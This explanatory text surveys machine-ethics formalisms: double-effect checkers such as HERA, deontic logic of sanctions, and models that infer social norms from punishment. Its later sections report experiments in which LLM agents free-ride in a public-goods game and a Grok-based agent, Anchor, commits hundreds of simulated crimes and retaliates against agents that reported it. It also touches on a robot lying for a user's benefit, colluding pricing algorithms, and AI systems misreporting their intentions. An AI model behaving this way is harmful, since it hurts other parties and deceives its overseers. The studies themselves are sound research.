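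Berreby and colleagues instead describe the scene once, without moral labels, and then apply the ethical rules. The scene contains both a switch and a man on a bridge. An event counts as bad if it takes away something a person has a right to, such as staying alive. The program traces causes and effects. It forbids pushing the man because the resulting collision stops the train and so prevents a collision with the five. It permits throwing the switch because the collision that follows does not prevent anything bad.

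Their program identifies a cause by tracing a chain of events from it to the effect, not by working out what would have happened without it. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, the chain runs from her throw to the broken glass, and Billy's spare rock makes no difference. But to decide whether an act prevented an event, the program must consider events that did not happen. It checks that the act removed a condition the event needed, that the event's other conditions held, and that the event did not happen.

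HERA, a software library for robots, applies the doctrine of double effect to causal models. It builds on *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas*, in which Bentzen reduced the question of whether an act is permissible to whether a logical formula is true. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes the library's other principles, including a utilitarian rule that permits only the acts with the highest total utility. When the principles disagree, the robot can hesitate or ask a person for advice.

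In one example, a care robot tells Mr Smith it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gives him a false belief (worth −1), which motivates him to exercise and become healthy (worth 5). The utilitarian rule permits the lie, but the doctrine of double effect forbids it because the false belief is a means to his health.

| Implementation | Source of the agent's intention | Test for whether harm is a means |
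|---|---|---|
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | An obligation the modeller enters | Remove the people and things involved in the harm |
| Pereira and Saptawijaya, later version | A goal the modeller enters | Suppose the harm had not happened |
| Berreby and colleagues | Not represented separately | Follow the chain of causes from the harm |
| HERA | A list the modeller enters for each act | Suppose the harm had not happened |

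These programs can give different verdicts even in simple cases. If diverting a trolley would save one person and kill another, Berreby and colleagues' rule permits it, because the harm affects no more people than the benefit. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version and HERA require a positive net benefit, so they forbid it.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a paper on language models, states the doctrine in ordinary words in a constitution, or written set of principles, for a "deontological agent". One article forbids intending harm as a means or an end, but treats harm foreseen as a side effect as "potentially permissible". The article gives no test for what counts as a means, so a model that follows it would have to interpret the loop case for itself. Logicians have also continued to formalise other principles, such as the test in *Formalizing Kantian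 Ethics* (2026) of whether an act would still achieve its purpose if everyone acted the same way.

### Checking a whole plan

A robot usually carries out a series of acts, and judging each one separately can be misleading because an act that does some harm now may be necessary for a much greater benefit later. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore applies the doctrine of double effect to whole plans. A plan is permissible only if no act in it is bad in itself, the planner's goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state has positive utility.

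The condition about means is difficult to check because several steps can have the same effect. For example, if a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle so that someone can see an object, deleting the light from either step alone leaves the object visible. The program has to delete it from both steps to detect that light is a means.

Deleting an effect from every step does not always work either. If a plan presses a light switch twice, removing both presses does not change the light's final state, but removing only one does. The program must therefore consider every combination of steps, and each further step with the same effect doubles the number of combinations.

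Lindner and colleagues compare the worst-case difficulty of checking a plan under different principles:

| Principle | What the program must rule out | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No act may be bad in itself | A bad act in the plan | Polynomial time |
| Double effect | A combination of deletions that shows harm to be a means | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | A better final state that some other plan could reach | PSPACE-complete |
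| No harm that the agent could avoid, by acting or not acting | Another plan that avoids one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |

A program can check a principle quickly, even for long plans, if the task takes polynomial time. For a co-NP-complete task, it can quickly confirm that a plan is impermissible if it is given a combination that proves it, but no known method quickly confirms every permissible plan. PSPACE-complete tasks are at least as hard and probably harder. The doctrine of double effect is easier to check than the utilitarian rule because the program only has to examine variations of one plan, instead of searching for a better one. However, the doctrine permits plans that are far from the best available.

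These are worst cases, and a plan in which each harm occurs once needs few deletions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic is even harder in theory, because no program can settle every question the logic can express. But in their two trolley simulations, checking the conditions about prohibition, intention and means took about a second in total.

A program that rejects a plan should also be able to explain why. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) extends the planning approach to generate these explanations. For one plan, it identifies the badness of lying as both necessary and sufficient to make the plan impermissible.

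### Verdicts that depend on the description

Critics can object that the verdict depends on how the modeller describes the act. In the loop case, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test forbids throwing the switch if the bad effect is written as "the man is dead", because the program removes only the man. If the modeller writes "the trolley hits the man" instead, the program removes the trolley too. Nothing then threatens the five, so the program would treat the hit as a side effect and permit throwing the switch.

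HERA has a similar weakness. In one example, a boat will sink with four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest person into the sea. HERA permits this because he would have drowned anyway, so the act does not cause his death. If the boat had one lifebelt and he would have been wearing it when the boat sank, throwing him overboard without it would cause his death. But in a model with the same variables, the others would still be saved by the lighter boat, not by his death. HERA would therefore permit the act, just as it permits throwing the switch in the side-track case. It would forbid the act only if the modeller counted going overboard as a harm in itself.

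The choice of utilities matters as much as the choice of events. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) discusses Juno, a system that used the doctrine to run a smart home and would not evacuate it. The model assigned a negative utility to having the lights on because they consume resources. If people needed light to escape a fire, a strict version of the doctrine would treat the lights as a bad means and forbid turning them on.

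The planning version adds up the utility of every fact in the final state, including facts the plan did not affect. A plan that saves one person and kills five as a side effect scores 1 − 5 = −4 and fails. If the modeller also lists ten onlookers who were never in danger, each worth 1, the same plan scores 6 and passes. Comparing the final state with what would have happened without the plan would correct this.

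Berreby and colleagues partly address this problem, because a modeller who has to use one neutral description for many cases has less freedom to tailor it to a preferred verdict. But they treat pushing as neutral in itself, while the planning version gives it a value of −1. Both programs forbid pushing the man off the footbridge, but this difference could decide the verdict if the push instead sent him out of the way of one trolley and into the path of another. Somebody still has to make a moral judgement about whether an act is bad in itself before the program runs.

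### Whether intention bears on permissibility

Thomson, in later work, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argue that an agent's intention usually bears on how we should judge the agent, not on whether the act is permissible. If one bystander throws the switch to save the five and another throws it because he wants the one person dead, the same people live and die in both cases. We may think much worse of the second bystander, but it seems strange to tell him that he must let the five die because his motive is bad.

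An example from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord shows how this problem can arise for machines. Two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and one of them has learned to kill dogs whenever it can. The doctrine permits the ordinary car to hit the dog but forbids the other car to. The doctrine also forbids hitting the person, because that does more harm than good, so the second car has no permissible option. An engineer would want it to hit the dog and then go back for repair.

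As Pereira and Saptawijaya summarise him, Scanlon explains the doctrine's appeal by distinguishing two uses of moral judgement. A critical judgement assesses how someone decided to act, while a deliberative judgement assesses whether an act is permissible, given general principles and their exceptions. On this view, people who accept the doctrine mistake a criticism of the agent's reasoning for a reason not to act. In a dissertation, Markoč (2016) similarly argues that intentions are never in themselves a reason why an act is permissible or not, though he accepts that they may show what kind of people we are and whether we deserve blame.

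Defenders of the doctrine can reply that Scanlon attacks an unusually strict version of it, in which, according to Wołk, permissibility depends solely on intention. The programs described here also test consequences and causes. But this reply does not resolve the case of the two cars, because intention is the only difference between them and still reverses the verdict.

Experiments on the public cannot settle whether intention ought to matter, but they give the critics a little support. In the study that Malle reports, participants mostly defended verdicts of permissibility by citing consequences. A designer who agrees with the critics could drop the conditions about aims and use intention only to judge blame, but keep the condition about means, which needs only the causal structure. Berreby and colleagues' program already comes close to this. It treats using harm as a means and intending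 harm as the same thing, so it gives both bystanders at the switch the same verdict.

### Whose intention is it?

When the agent is a machine, its "intention" may be only what its designers wrote down. HERA's modellers list the intended effects of each act by hand. If they list only good ones, the act passes the conditions about aims, whatever drives the robot's behaviour. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulations, the researchers entered an obligation to save the two people, and the program used it to derive an intention to save them. The conditions about aims did not affect the verdicts, since both throwing the switch and pushing passed them.

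The objection is weaker for planning systems. Their designers also write the goal, but the planner searches for acts that achieve it, so the goal helps explain what the system does.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would require any system to make its intentions and prohibitions available before anyone checks it against the doctrine. They accept that this rules out systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Asking such a system what it intends would not solve the problem, because its answer might not be honest.

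The counterfactual definition of intention could help machines infer an agent's aims from its choices. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord warn that utilities alone are not enough to identify an agent's intentions, because an agent may not intend a valuable result that it thinks it cannot achieve.

Systems that only maximise a reward have no separate goal to inspect. For these, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest specifying goal states that the system must pursue while it collects reward. The checker could then read the system's intention directly from those goal states, but the designers would again have written them.

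## Sanctions as a cost, as a definition of obligation and as a verdict

The programs that apply the doctrine of double effect test what an act causes and what the agent intends, but they do not represent how other people will respond. A sanction can enter a model as a cost the agent expects, as part of the definition of an obligation, or as the model's output, when a program works out how severe a response someone deserves. A model built for one of these purposes often handles the others poorly.

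### Sanctions as a cost

The expected penalty for an act is the probability of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. Suppose an act brings a gain of 10 and a penalty of 15, and the agent keeps the gain even if caught. If the probability of detection is 0.5, the expected penalty is 7.5, which leaves an expected net gain of 2.5. At 0.8, the expected penalty is 12, which leaves an expected net loss of 2. The gain and the expected penalty are equal at a probability of two thirds.

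Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, builds a theory of crime on this calculation. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the offender's gain, f is the penalty, p is the probability of conviction and U turns an amount into a utility. If utility equals the amount, the formula gives 10 − 15p for the act above.

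For such an offender, a harsher penalty can make up for a lower chance of being caught. A penalty of 120 with a detection rate of 0.1 deters as well as a penalty of 15 with a rate of 0.8, and it needs far fewer police. Becker shows that if all offenders were like this, the cheapest policy would be to convict hardly anyone and punish those few extremely harshly. He notes that judges and juries might then be unwilling to convict.

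The effect of a sanction also depends on people's attitudes to risk. A larger penalty deters people who dislike risk more than a higher chance of conviction does, and the reverse is true for people who like risk. Becker reports a common opinion among people with judicial experience that certainty deters more than severity, and infers that offenders tend to like risk. The inference depends on his assumption that offenders maximise expected utility, but they might instead give little thought to penalties that seem remote.

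A sanction treated as a cost can discourage an act but cannot forbid it. Becker asks how many offences society should permit, given what it costs to prevent them. In his model, a fine for dumping waste is equivalent to a licence fee of the same amount, although only the fine expresses disapproval. If nobody can detect a theft, the expected penalty is zero and the theft scores its full gain of 10. The calculation can help a machine predict what a self-interested person will do, or the expected penalty for its own acts, but it gives no reason to call the undetected theft wrong.

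### Fearing punishment and caring about the norm

Many people follow norms even when nobody can punish them. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, model this by adding a term for social appropriateness to the utility of money:

u(a) = v(money from a) + γN(a)

N(a) is how appropriate society considers act a, and γ is how much the person cares about that. To measure N, the researchers ask people to rate each possible act on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants win money if they choose the most common rating, so they have a reason to report what others think rather than their own opinion.

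Krupka and Weber tested the model on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. In one version, the dictator starts with $10 and can give some away. In the other, each player starts with $5 and the dictator can give or take. The possible divisions are the same, but people were more generous in the second version, and they rated taking money as far less appropriate than not giving any.

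The model can explain this. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 4, each dollar is worth 1, and an equal split has an appropriateness of 0.6. The equal split then scores 5 + 4 × 0.6 = 7.4. If not giving has an appropriateness of −0.4, keeping all $10 scores 8.4, so the dictator keeps it. If taking has an appropriateness of −0.9, ending up with $10 scores only 6.4, so the dictator leaves the equal split in place. A utility function based only on money would predict the same choice in both versions.

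Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, describe a later model by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov that has the same form but calculates appropriateness from the game itself. An outcome is less appropriate the greater the players' total dissatisfaction, which depends on the gap between what they get and what they could have got. The model needs no survey, but it implies that people will always prefer an outcome that is better for everyone. In experiments, however, some people tell the truth even when a lie would earn more for both players.

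Capraro and Perc propose replacing society's view with the person's own:

u(a) = v(money from a) + μP(a)

P(a) is how right the person thinks the act is, and μ is how much that matters to them. In one experiment that Capraro and Perc review, advice about what others considered appropriate made players in a dictator game more generous only when their choices were public. In another, asking people what they personally thought was morally right raised online donations to charity by 44 per cent. These results favour personal norms as an explanation of private choices. They are weaker evidence about public choices, since Capraro and Perc found no study that compared the effects of different norms when others could see the choice. They also cite a working paper in which some people followed their own norm and others followed society's when the two conflicted, so a model with terms for both norms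 might predict better.

Changing the chance of detection reveals the difference between fearing a penalty and caring about a norm. The table uses the earlier example of an act with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 15 to compare someone who minds only the penalty with someone who also loses 12 by breaking the norm.

| Probability of detection | Minds only the penalty | Also minds breaking the norm |
|---|---|---|
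| 0.8 | −2 | −14 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 | −9.5 |
| 0 | +10 | −2 |

Both people refrain when detection is likely, so an observer who saw them only then could not tell them apart. A designer who includes both terms also has to avoid counting the same disapproval twice.

In these models, a person who cares about a norm will still break it for a large enough gain. If the gain rose from 10 to 13, the person in the right-hand column would break the norm whenever detection was impossible. Neither norm term measures whether the norm is good. If a society approves of cheating outsiders, N is high for cheating them, and P is high for anyone who sincerely agrees.

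A single number for appropriateness can also hide the fact that some people disapprove and others don't. In *Towards a computational model of social norms*, Bölöni, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) score behaviour on values such as dignity, generosity and politeness, with separate scores for the viewpoints of the agent, peers and the public. Their model can represent someone who loses dignity in the public's view by doing something they see nothing wrong with.

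### Obligation defined by sanctions

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In the 1950s, Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining obligation in terms of necessity and a sanction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* presents it, the definition is:

O(p) = □(¬p → s)

The box means "necessarily", ¬ means "not", and s stands for something like "the sanction has been invoked". So p is obligatory if the sanction follows in every possible situation where p is false. An act is forbidden if doing it necessarily brings the sanction, and permitted if one can do it without the sanction. Stig Kanger independently reached an equivalent definition, using a constant for "all normative demands are met".

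Anderson also assumed that the sanction can be avoided, so obligations cannot conflict. If throwing the switch and leaving it alone were both forbidden, each would bring the sanction, and the bystander could not avoid it. The logic therefore cannot represent a person who does wrong whatever they choose.

Another consequence resembles the problem of side effects in logics of intention. If p is obligatory and necessarily leads to q, then q is obligatory too. A dentist obliged to fill a tooth would also be obliged to cause pain if filling the tooth necessarily hurt.

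Taking s to mean an actual sanction gives the wrong result for unpunished wrongs. Suppose Sharon steals the T-shirt on purpose and nobody finds out. Since it is possible to take the shirt without punishment, the definition implies that she had no obligation to pay. It also gives the wrong result if a government reliably punishes anyone who shelters a refugee. If the punishment is certain enough to count as necessary, sheltering refugees is forbidden under the definition, however admirable it is.

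A single wrongful conviction does not make an innocent act forbidden, because the same act would normally go unpunished. But s is still true of the innocent prisoner's situation. If a program treats s as a sign of a broken obligation, as it does when it identifies s with the failure to meet all demands, it will wrongly conclude that an obligation was broken.

Defenders can reply that s means liability to sanction, which was one of Anderson's own readings. An undetected thief is still liable to punishment, while an innocent person is not, even if a court has convicted them. People who shelter refugees may be legally but not morally liable, so the modeller has to say which kind of liability s represents.

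In chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill similarly argued that to call an act wrong is to imply that the person "ought to be punished in some way or other for doing it", whether by law, public opinion or conscience. The undetected thief and the innocent prisoner are not counterexamples to this claim, because the thief ought to be punished and the prisoner ought not to be. Mill allowed that there may be good reasons not to enforce a duty in a particular case. He also used punishment to distinguish duties from acts that we would like people to do but would not blame them for omitting, such as acts of generosity. A model that only gives good acts a higher score does not make this distinction.

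Mill's claim fits some outputs of moral judgement better than others. If a doctor gives a patient a harmful drug because a colleague has secretly switched the labels, the patient should not have received it, but the doctor does not deserve punishment. A program that treated every act as permissible unless it deserved punishment would classify giving the drug as permissible.

The reply about liability is circular if liability means that others may permissibly punish the person, because it then uses permissibility to explain obligation, and deontic logic defines one in terms of the other. Reading s as "someone has violated a norm" makes the circularity more obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the logic can still be useful as a formal tool. A program could use it to work out what follows from a list of violations, but someone would have to write the list.

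### Applying the definition to actions

Anderson's formula applies to statements, which makes it awkward for judging what somebody does. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, looks back on a version from 1988 that applies to actions:

F(α) = [α]V

An action is forbidden if doing it leads to a state where the violation marker V is true. An action is permitted if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden. This version can represent the order of events. Doing one action and then another is forbidden if the first leads to a state in which the second is forbidden.

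The modeller still has to decide how to treat actions that people can perform in more than one way. For example, someone can drive home within the speed limit or above it. If "forbidden" means that every way of doing the action leads to a violation, driving home is permitted, but if it means that at least one way does, driving home is forbidden. According to *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics*, both definitions have implausible consequences.

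Looking only at the final state causes further trouble. Ron van der Meyden objected that Meyer's logic can permit someone to kill the president and then open a door, so long as it permits opening the door after the killing. His solution was to mark each individual step as permitted or not, and to permit a sequence only if every step in it is permitted. In the opposite case, a person may already be in violation. A thief who drinks a glass of water is still a thief afterwards, so V is still true and the logic forbids drinking the water. Later work that Meyer describes avoids this by comparing the state before the action with the state after it:

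| Violation before? | Violation after? | Status of the action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Forbidden, and makes things worse | Stealing a shirt |
| No | No | Permitted, and changes nothing | Buying a shirt |
| Yes | Yes | Forbidden only in the old sense, and changes nothing | Drinking water after the theft |
| Yes | No | Permitted, and makes things better | Going back to pay |

Meyer also recommends a separate marker for each norm, so that after someone drinks the water, the only violation still marked is the old theft. Separate markers also help with rules about what to do after breaking another rule, such as "do not kill, but if you kill, do it gently". A single marker would be true of both a cruel killer and a gentle one, whereas separate markers show that the cruel killer broke both parts of the rule and the gentle one only the first. The markers don't show how serious each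 breach is.

### Sanctions as a verdict

Some systems need to work out how severe a response an agent deserves. They cannot do this from the degree of blameworthiness alone. The bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people scores 1 for the one death, so a program that based punishment directly on that score would impose the maximum.

The penalty someone deserves can also differ from the penalty needed to deter them. If a person gains 10 from an act and weighs that gain only against the expected penalty, the penalty must exceed 20 to deter them when the detection rate is 0.5, and 100 when it is 0.1. Yet a shoplifter does not seem to deserve five times the punishment just because the shop has fewer cameras. A program that recommends penalties should therefore indicate which of the two it is calculating.

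Two sanctions can be equally severe for the offender but have different consequences overall. Becker notes that a fine costs society little beyond the expense of collecting it, because other people receive the money. Prison harms the offender and also costs everyone else money.

Researchers on normative multi-agent systems study how norms can coordinate groups of software agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes this field as treating sanctions as changes to the agents' payoffs. A graded sanction is then a larger or smaller change. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) mentions a proposal for a public regulator that imposes escalating penalties on software agents that collude in a market. Unlike a single violation marker, escalating penalties can distinguish a repeat offender from an agent that breaks a rule once.

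Agents can also set the penalties themselves. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents spend tokens to punish others, with each token spent removing three from the punished agent. The number of tokens spent is a graded verdict, but an imperfect one, because an agent that spends none may approve of what the other did or may prefer to save its tokens and let someone else punish.

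### What punishment did in a public-goods game

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, including those that had contributed nothing.

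Before contributing, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members received another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing one another. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one.

Punishment in this game could make free-riding unprofitable. If all seven agents are in the same group and contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens back. An agent that contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything ends up with about 47.4, which is 15.4 more than if it had contributed too. If each of the six then spends one token to punish it, the free-rider loses 18 and would have done better to contribute.

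The table gives results for four of the models, along with earlier results for people from a study by Gürerk and colleagues.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 | Close to 0% in the final rounds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
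| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Llama agents contributed as much as people did with hardly any punishment, so they did not need frequent penalties to keep cooperating, though they may still have responded to the threat of punishment or to the rewards. The o3-mini agents all joined the group with sanctions and used punishment more readily, but their contributions barely changed from round to round.

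One of o1-mini's explanations does fit the view of sanctions as a cost: its stated reason for contributing nothing in the other group was that nobody there could enforce cooperation. But the agents chose their own group, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of possible punishment from existing differences between agents that chose different groups. Assigning them at random would have been a better test. The experiments date from early 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones in the table.

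### An agent that carried on after 54 sanctions

Hyland-Wood and colleagues followed what agents did after each penalty. They built a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model but with different personalities. The agents could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In the main test of sanctions, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere. In five runs, the chance that a report led to a sanction was based on Australian rates of legal action. In another five, a record of every action proved every report of a real crime.

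Over the ten runs, the agents committed 272 crimes and received 57 sanctions. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the crimes and received 54 of the sanctions. After 49 of the sanctions, the punished agent committed another crime, typically within one simulated hour, or about one turn. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when the agent had little time left to reoffend.

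Crime in this town still gained an agent more influence than it could expect to lose, so even a purely calculating agent would have continued. These results therefore do not show that sanctions fail to work on language models. By the researchers' rough estimate, an act of intimidation gained 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points with the complete record and 34 without it. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, more than 38 per cent of crimes would have had to lead to a sanction.

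But Anchor probably was not calculating in this way. Its prompt included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated reports against it as more conflict. Anagnou and Salge argue that a sanction can change an agent's behaviour only if it affects a stake, meaning something the agent acts to protect. In a 2020 study they cite, pricing algorithms trained by reinforcement learning kept prices high and punished price cuts with temporary price wars. Losing influence may have mattered less to Anchor than further conflict.

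There is some evidence that sanctions affected the other nine agents. In an earlier experiment in the same town, they committed 39 crimes over five runs without sanctions, 18 with uncertain proof and 9 with certain proof. But agents in that experiment could file reports only at the police station, and few did, so punishment can hardly explain the whole difference. The prompts had also told the agents how the town enforced its rules, and this announcement may have deterred more crime than the penalties did. The difference may also be chance, since the results varied greatly between runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the record-keeping system they were testing, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

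Other experiments they summarise had more success with sanctions. In one, simulated offenders committed fewer crimes when they perceived the punishment as more severe, although each made only one decision. In another, costly punishment helped agents based on one model to keep cooperating over many generations. But in a simulated market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed trades worked better than punishing those who broke them.

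Sanctions also had harmful side effects in the simulated town. In the main test, punished agents committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. A designer who counts only the crimes that sanctions deter will miss this harm.

In their last experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues had a dishonest organisation run the town and judge every report. Anchor, which belonged to that organisation, committed 71 crimes. The organisation upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints, but upheld all 55 false reports that the researchers had scripted against innocent agents. A program that judged wrongdoing by the sanctions actually imposed would have cleared Anchor of every crime and found innocent agents guilty 55 times.

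## Learning from sanctions what a community disapproves of

The dishonest organisation in the simulated town left a record of sanctions that made innocent people look guilty. When people punish what they really disapprove of, a record of sanctions can reveal unwritten rules. A driver new to a city can learn which manoeuvres other drivers resent from when they honk, and a program could learn the same thing from enough of these reactions.

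### The Classifier Norm Model

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn this way in simulated games. An agent can punish another by zapping it with a beam, and all agents see a shared record of who zapped whom. Each entry has four parts:

(i, j, c, z)

In the record, agent i was close enough to zap agent j, and c is what agent i could see just before it chose whether to do so. The last part, z, is 1 if agent i zapped agent j and 0 if it did not. The record does not include anyone's rewards, which companies may want to keep private.

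In the researchers' design, the Classifier Norm Model, each agent trains its own neural network on the record. The network estimates Ψ(c), the probability that the group would disapprove of what is visible in c. The agent then gets an extra reward that depends on whether it punishes as the group would:

- +α if it zaps someone and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- −β if it zaps someone and Ψ(c) is below 0.5
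- 0 if it does not zap anyone

In the main experiments, the penalty for punishing against the group's pattern (β) was twice the reward for punishing in line with it (α). An agent that was zapped froze for 25 time steps. If it was zapped again soon afterwards, it lost 10 points and was removed from the game for another 25 steps.

In one game, 16 agents eat berries of three colours and can replant any bush in a different colour. Berries of each colour grow faster the larger that colour's share of the bushes, so the group does best by settling on one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, the other half get twice as much from green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the other game, apples grow only if agents agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. An agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned and turns grey when it has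 been eating instead, which makes free-riders easy to spot.

Groups using the model earned more in both games than groups using the same learning algorithm without it. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement came from how agents used punishment. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish free-riders, the classifier learns that pattern and the extra reward reinforces it.

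Vinitsky and colleagues then changed parts of the design in the pollution game. When agents learned only from zaps they had observed themselves, they still earned more than the baseline, but less than with the public record. Making α and β equal reduced earnings slightly. The most harmful change was letting the classifier learn throughout training instead of freezing it partway, as in the original design. Earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the record contains no new examples of it, and the classifier loses what it had learned about the group's disapproval. This would be a serious problem in a real community, where a machine has to keep learning because norms change.

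### When silence counts as approval

The model treats every missed opportunity to punish as approval, but people often keep quiet about behaviour they dislike, such as littering. Suppose a program records 1,000 occasions on which a bystander could have reproached someone:

| Behaviour | Occasions | Reproaches | Classifier's estimate of disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping a queue | 100 | 60 | 0.95 |
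| Extorting money at gunpoint | 100 | 2 | 0.21 |
| Harmless behaviour | 800 | 8 | 0.12 |

The estimates are those of an ideal classifier trained as Vinitsky and colleagues describe, with equal total weight on punished and unpunished entries. It scores a behaviour above 0.5 only if people punish it more often than average, which here means more than 7 per cent of the time.

Everyone in this community may detest extortion, but reproaching someone with a gun is dangerous, so people rarely do it. The program therefore groups extortion with harmless behaviour and loses β whenever it objects to extortion. If other agents learn from the same record, they will object even less, and later records will look even more like approval. The problem is smaller in the two games, where an agent that zaps another loses little more than the time it takes.

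### Inferring a norm with Bayes' rule

A program can avoid this mistake by estimating separately whether people disapprove and how likely they are to show it. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) offers a framework for this. It treats a norm as a hidden cause that affects everyone in a place, while desires differ from person to person. In the simplest case, an actor either complies with a possible norm or does not, and a second person, the judge, can then object.

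Suppose a visitor to a canteen thinks there is a 0.5 probability of a norm that diners return their trays. Diners leave their trays 30 per cent of the time if the norm exists and 70 per cent if it does not. When the visitor sees one diner leave a tray, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the norm to 0.3. What the visitor should conclude next depends on how readily people in the canteen object:

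| | Chance of objection with the norm | Chance of objection without it | Norm's probability after an objection | Norm's probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting is safe | 40% | 5% | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Objecting is risky | 4% | 0.5% | 0.77 | 0.29 |

An objection is equally strong evidence of disapproval in both canteens. Silence noticeably lowers the probability of disapproval where objecting is safe, but hardly changes it where objecting is risky. The program therefore needs an estimate of how often people in each place act on their disapproval. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls the informal rules about enforcement "metanorms" and notes that they vary substantially across societies. A program trained where people speak up readily would underestimate disapproval when people in a more reserved community stay silent.

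Tan and Ong asked 200 people in the United States to make such inferences about returning trays and dropping litter. In the tray story, participants thought the norm less likely after the actor left the tray, and more likely again if the judge objected. The researchers compared three models, in which norms change what people want, act on behaviour directly, or do both. All three models correlated with participants' conclusions about the tray at 0.94 or higher. The model in which norms only change desires had the highest correlation, 0.98, but in the litter story it overestimated the norm's probability after someone littered or a witness kept quiet. The experiment therefore supports the general method more than any one version of it. The norms were familiar, so participants did not have to work out what the rule might be.

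### Inferring why the punisher punished

In the canteen without a norm, a few people still object because they personally dislike mess. Punishers can have worse motives, such as spite or profit. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, propose that observers judge the act and the punisher together. In their model, observers assume that an authority compares possible punishments by adding up three considerations:

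α_self × U_self + α_target × U_target + α_justice × U_justice

U_self is the authority's own gain or loss from the punishment, U_target is the harm to the person punished, and U_justice is how well the punishment fits the wrongness of the act. The weights represent the authority's motives. For example, an authority with a negative α_target wants to hurt the target. An observer uses inverse planning to infer the three weights and the wrongness of the act from the chosen punishment.

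The researchers tested this with stories about invented societies, so that participants could not rely on norms they already knew. In one, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". The 358 participants in the first study treated punishment as strong evidence that the act was wrong when they had read that the authority cared about justice. The effect was about half as large when they had read that the authority did not particularly care about it. If they already believed that the act was harmless, punishment made them think worse of the authority.

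When participants knew an act was wrong and an authority did nothing about it, they concluded that the authority was biased in the offender's favour, rather than simply treating its inaction as approval. In a second study, participants learned more from punishment by the target's ally than by a competitor, because an ally has less reason to punish.

With its parameters fitted only to the first study, the model predicted changes in participants' beliefs about wrongness in two later studies with a correlation of 0.87. The best simple model, which used the harm to the target but ignored the authority's motives, reached 0.70. However, participants had read short descriptions of the authority's motives and relationships, whereas a program would usually have to estimate these from much messier evidence.

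More evidence does not always bring observers into agreement. In a final study, participants saw the authority punish daxing harshly four times. Those who at first thought daxing was wrong and those who at first trusted the authority ended up with similar views. But people who started with opposite beliefs about daxing remained two points apart on a seven-point scale. They also came to differ by about 1.7 points on whether the authority cared about justice. Two programs with different starting beliefs could draw opposite conclusions from the same record, even if both reasoned correctly.

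*Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (2022) argues that when people choose a punishment, they consider what observers will conclude about their values and motives. A harsh reproach may therefore reflect a wish to look principled as well as disapproval of the act.

### A sanction as information

A punishment can convey a message without doing much harm. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expected harmless but communicative punishments to be as effective as harmful ones. A model that represents a sanction only as a loss of points cannot explain this expectation.

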